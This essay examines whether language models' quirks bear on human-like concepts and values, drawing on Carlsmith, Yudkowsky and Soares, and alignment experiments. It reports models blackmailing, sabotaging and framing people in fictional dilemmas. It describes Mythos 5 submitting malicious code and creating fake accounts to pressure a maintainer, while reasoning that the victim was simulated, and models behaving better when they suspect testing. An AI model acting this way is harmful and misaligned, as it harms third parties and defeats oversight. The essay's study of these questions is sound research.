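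The philosopher Robert Long, in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*, criticises two common reactions to models' mistakes. One is to dismiss models because they make things up and contradict themselves. The other is to reply that people do this too, as if that removed the difference. Long argues that the existence of errors shows little, but that a specific pattern of errors can support an argument about how a system works. He takes the reversal curse, for example, as a sign that models store knowledge quite differently from people. In Bayesian terms, the fact that models make mistakes has a likelihood ratio of about 1 because every hypothesis predicts it, but which mistakes they make, and under what conditions, can have a ratio far from 1.

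A more radical position is that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if we already have a theoretical reason to think it relevant. The motive is reasonable, since people readily see minds where there are none. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that the rule still has an absurd consequence.

Suppose the ability is understanding language, and the theoretical feature is some link between a system's words and the world. The rule's defenders accept that the feature makes understanding more likely, and that behaviour becomes informative once we know whether the feature is present. Here is an invented set of probabilities that fits their view:

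| | System passes a test | System fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of understanding, if the feature is present | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of understanding, if the feature is absent | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the feature is present | 33% | 60% |
| Overall chance of understanding | 40% | 40% |

The rule requires the overall chance to be the same whether the system passes or fails. With these numbers, that is possible only if the feature is more likely in a system that fails. Rushing proves that this holds in general, so anyone who follows the rule must treat failure at conversation as a sign that a system's words are connected to the world.

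A weaker rule would let behaviour count as very slight evidence. Rushing replies that this usually leads to the same absurdity, and that when it doesn't, the rule's defenders must think the behaviour is very common whether or not a system has the ability. That belief is implausible for rocks and tables, but reasonable for famous biases such as the framing effect in a system trained on human text.

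Giving such biases little weight fits Rushing's advice to weigh behaviour by the best available causal accounts of how it arose, and to revise those accounts when the behaviour is surprising. Rushing also quotes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues more cautiously that until researchers understand how models work inside, they can neither assert nor deny that a model's processing resembles a person's. Her caution seems right for firm conclusions, but a likelihood ratio can shift the odds without settling the question.

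### What would favour shared cognition over imitation

The most useful evidence would be a bias that we would expect if models shared human cognition, but not if they only imitated people. Researchers could look for an effect in people that nobody had described when the model was trained, then give the model the same test. They would need to publish their predictions in advance and include changes to the test that should not affect people, such as the misspellings Tjuatja and colleagues used.

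If such a match had a 60% chance under shared cognition and a 10% chance under imitation, it would multiply the odds of shared cognition by 6, as much as 15 independent findings like the framing effect in the earlier example combined. A sceptic could put the 10% figure much higher, because a very good imitator would also extend human habits to new cases, as GPT-4o may have done with the monkeys. A single match would then be less decisive than a series of matches across unrelated effects, especially if the model also matched people in the size of the effects and in which items were hardest.

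Another test, similar to varying mental load, is to vary how long a model reasons. According to a common theory of human judgment, fast intuition produces many biases and slower deliberation can override them. Kraishan allowed models different amounts of reasoning and found that their biases did not reliably shrink as they reasoned more. However, the length of reasoning varied little in some models. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning however high the limit was. Telling models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it, but five items are too few to be sure of the effect.

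Lampinen and colleagues found that models came closer to the human pattern on the Wason task. People who spent longer on it were more accurate, and a chain of thought helped strong models with its unfamiliar rules. As with position bias, extra reasoning seems to help more when there is a right answer to work out.

Changing the training text would separate the hypotheses more directly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the content and amount of training data to see whether content effects still emerge. For example, researchers could train a small model on artificial text in which believable statements are common but every inference is valid. If the model still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, it couldn't have copied that habit from the text. Removing only psychologists' descriptions of biases would be a weaker test, because ordinary writers' mistakes would remain.

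## Whether the quirks count against shared concepts and values

A language model can favour the letter A and still know what honesty is. Whether its quirks count against a likeness to people depends on which of these claims someone is making:

1. The model reads its input as people do.
2. It stores knowledge as people do, so that it can use a fact from either side.
3. It has human concepts, meaning that it applies words such as "honest" and "harmful" to roughly the same cases as people.
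4. Human values move it, so that it avoids an action because the action is dishonest or harmful.

Misspelled questions mostly test the first claim, and the reversal curse mostly tests the second. The fourth claim matters most for safety and is the hardest to test.

### One false answer with four causes

A car-insurance form asks, "Have you had an accident in the past five years?" Four drivers who each had an accident four years ago answer "no".

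| Driver | Reason for the answer | What would correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Reads "five" as "three" | Larger print |
| Ben | Has forgotten the accident | A copy of the repair bill |
| Cleo | Thinks that only spoken falsehoods are dishonest | An explanation of what honesty covers |
| Dan | Wants a cheaper policy | A reason to care, or a penalty |

Each of them gives the insurer the same false statement, but only Dan's shows a lack of honest motives. Ana remembers the accident, knows what honesty is and is trying to be honest, so she fails only at the first of the four levels.

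The direction of the errors can help tell Ana from Dan. If each of them fills in 100 forms and gives ten false answers, Ana's misreadings should raise the price about as often as they lower it, while all ten of Dan's false answers should save him money.

Researchers can try remedies on a model, such as correcting the spelling of a question or adding a missing fact to the prompt. If the remedy works, the failure is no reason to doubt that the model has the concept of harm. Such failures can still be dangerous, as when a misread label leads to a patient getting the wrong dose.

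### When a change of label changes the choice

A critic can reply that knowing what honesty is doesn't make anyone honest. A value should lead to the same choice whenever the relevant facts are the same. If someone reported an accident on a form with boxes marked "yes" and "no" but hid it on a form with boxes marked "A" and "B", and had read both forms correctly, we would doubt that honesty explained the choice. The same doubt seems to apply to models that lean towards "no" whichever action "no" stands for.

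The reply is right about only some cases. A label may distort how a model reports a judgment without changing the judgment, as seems to have happened in models whose yes–no answers moved while their written decisions stayed steady. A label can also tip a choice between two options that are almost equally good, and a person with firm values might settle such a choice by flipping a coin. The reply is strongest when the model has understood the situation and one option is clearly worse, but an irrelevant label still changes what the model does.

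### The dispute over strange drives

Whether human concepts bring human values with them is part of a larger dispute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high marks in training. They expect a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to take over the world and pursue those drives until almost nothing that people value remains. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. In his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson takes their lesson to be that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances.

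In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts AI training with human evolution. Evolution could not make people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Pretraining, however, gives a model concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, so later training can build motives from them. Carlsmith accepts that a model may understand a concept without caring about it. He claims only that early understanding makes caring more likely.

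Carlsmith also distinguishes concepts from values. He uses "human-like motivations" to mean motivations built from human concepts, whether or not any person has those motivations. An AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would qualify if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but they argue on the book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, who are far more likely to produce one act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than all of Shakespeare, but will still fail. They think an AI might end up with drives loosely related to kindness, but that caring in the right way is a very narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that flourishing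 people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so an AI has to care specifically about people flourishing.

The monkey analogy illustrates their view better than it supports it. Monkeys type at random, while a pretrained model already writes fluently about kindness, and the dispute is about how far from the target the model starts.

### Judging a model by what it does

Carlsmith also objects to the level of description. A model's behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, but so does a person's, so he recommends comparing what the whole system does, not how its parts work. This is compatible with dxu's demand, in the exchange with Cannell, for evidence from inside the model, because dxu and Carlsmith are addressing different questions. Showing that a model thinks as people do requires internal evidence, but its actions can provide a good deal of evidence about whether it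 will act decently. Even a model whose representations had fully converged with human ones might not care about what they represent.

By this standard, Carlsmith finds current models fairly human. Simple training methods have produced reasonable behaviour that carries over fairly well to new inputs. He complains that pessimists count a chatbot's bizarre outbursts as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the lack of further outbursts as evidence that it is easier.

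A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that good behaviour is weak evidence because the pessimists' theory also predicts it. An AI that cared only about reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape its controls. In Bayesian terms, the two sides expect nearly the same behaviour from today's models, so that behaviour has a likelihood ratio near 1. Strange behaviour is also weak evidence if both sides expect some of it.

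### Whether safety requires human-like motives

Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI could be safe even if its motives were alien. He imagines one AI that follows honesty and another that follows "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and then does something catastrophic rather than merely odd. People's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases. If Bob and Sally agree about everyday cases, we don't assume that Bob will deceive us in an unusual one just because his concept differs slightly from Sally's.

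Image-recognition networks offer a precedent, since they are reliable enough for many uses even though altered images can fool them. Carlsmith argues that a slightly wrong concept of a cat is good enough for recognising cats in new photographs, but that producing the most catlike image possible pushes the concept to its limits. He hopes that safety will be more like recognition, with an AI rejecting actions such as lying or resisting shutdown, as a person of principle does, without trying to maximise honesty or anything else.

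The comparison is less reassuring if an AI searches for exceptions. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in 1,000. An AI that considers a single dishonest plan has a 0.1% chance of finding it acceptable. If it examines 2,000 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 86\%$$

An AI with an ambitious goal might look for gaps in its own rules, much as people look for tax loopholes, whereas a classifier that labels photographs doesn't search for ones it will mislabel. When a questioner raised this problem at a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith agreed that it was a reason for fear, but thought it less clear that it would affect an AI that simply rejects certain actions.

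In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face options unlike any in its training, so unusual cases would become normal. Carlsmith replies that the change could be gradual. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to seize power, test it at that level, and keep training it on the tasks it performs. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can train on tasks close enough to the ones that matter.

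Carlsmith grants that alien motives would make an AI's behaviour harder to predict. He finds it plausible that current models already have such motives, calls relying on them in more powerful systems "extremely scary", and wants researchers to find alternatives. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is also very worried about later models, though he describes most current ones as pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

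Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's weirdness as evidence that it is pursuing something other than what its developers intended. A quirk supports this conclusion only if it affects what the model tries to do. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry", for example, isn't pursuing a strange goal.

### Whether trained values carry over

Better evidence comes from training a model to behave well in one setting and testing it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could get its way through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior after different kinds of further training.

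| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that included ethical reasoning worked much better. The most efficient training put the user in the dilemma and had the assistant give advice. This training also produced the best overall result on a broader audit, whereas training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

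A model that had learned only a list of forbidden acts would be unlikely to behave differently after practice in giving advice, so the result is good evidence that training can give a model something that works like a general value. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested a limited range of misdeeds.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude, though the rate was quite high even for Claude. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way a science fiction story would go.

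An honest novelist can write a convincing blackmailer, even though people don't usually lose their morals when they are given a different name. A fair comparison would ask people to continue the same scenario without making clear whether it was fiction. Many might also choose sabotage because they thought it made a better story. Unlike a novelist's character, though, a model playing a character may have access to real emails.

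The experiments also suggest that a storage failure can sometimes affect values. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The models then answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn what Claude values without fully applying that knowledge to itself.

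The good transfer that Kutasov and colleagues achieved may be the exception. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits with Kutasov and colleagues' experience, since they found their best training data after more obvious choices had done badly.

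Human values can also be narrow. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another. Poor transfer is therefore not unique to models, though models may divide up situations differently. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved partly because their safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. Good conduct in conversation did not reliably carry over to settings where the models could act.

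### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A more serious gap between words and actions appeared in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

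In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier steps, and they edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked about the situation after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. When allowed to continue after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

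Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three of the six.

Mythos 5 could evidently apply the concept of harm to this case when someone asked. It may have failed to do so during the task, since many of the models' attacks involved no reasoning about real-world harm. But its errors leaned in one direction, like Dan's. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though a human programmer who used an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated,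 which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they had no direct evidence from training.

People also reason in self-serving ways and do things they would condemn if asked. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. People who only heard the experiment described expected that they would refuse at some point, but about two-thirds of the participants in the best-known version continued to the highest level.

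People and Mythos 5 may differ in how they respond to evidence of harm. Milgram's participants obeyed less when the victim was closer, and only 30% continued to the end when they had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate. Mythos 5 kept attacking at the same rate as evidence of a real victim accumulated, until the summary included an instruction to stop. But Milgram's participants could see or hear the victim, while Mythos 5 had only a few lines added to a long summary. In a closer test, researchers would give people a long and absorbing task, put the same facts in their notes, and ask only half of them whether continuing would hurt anyone.

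Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. They may have behaved better for that reason, as people do when they think someone is watching.

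GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if they were removed. This makes it hard to judge likeness by behaviour, as Carlsmith recommends, unless the tests include cases where an attack would be easy.

### Which quirks bear on values

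Miscounted letters and glitch tokens don't bear on values, because they come from how the model reads text and involve no choice between better and worse actions. Opinions that change with a typo would bear on values only if the model could restore the correct text and its opinion still changed. The reversal curse is mainly a failure of recall. It could affect values if a model had learned a principle but couldn't recall it when it had to act. The gap between "Claude" and "you" suggests this could happen.

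Preferences for a particular letter or for the word "no" bear only indirectly on whether a model shares human values. When they decide a close dilemma, they show that the model had no firm view, and many people don't have one either. They would count against its values if they decided a case where one option was clearly worse, particularly if the answer led straight to an action. Self-preference also counts against its values when the words "your own" raise the score it gives, because a fair judge should ignore them.

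The change of name and the attacks on the maintainer are the most directly relevant to values. Both concern what a model does when it can cause harm, and in the attacks the model could recognise the harm when asked. Neither is clearly non-human, since people also act out characters and do things they have called wrong. The strangest quirks, such as glitch tokens, reveal much less about values because they affect how a model handles text rather than what it tries to achieve.
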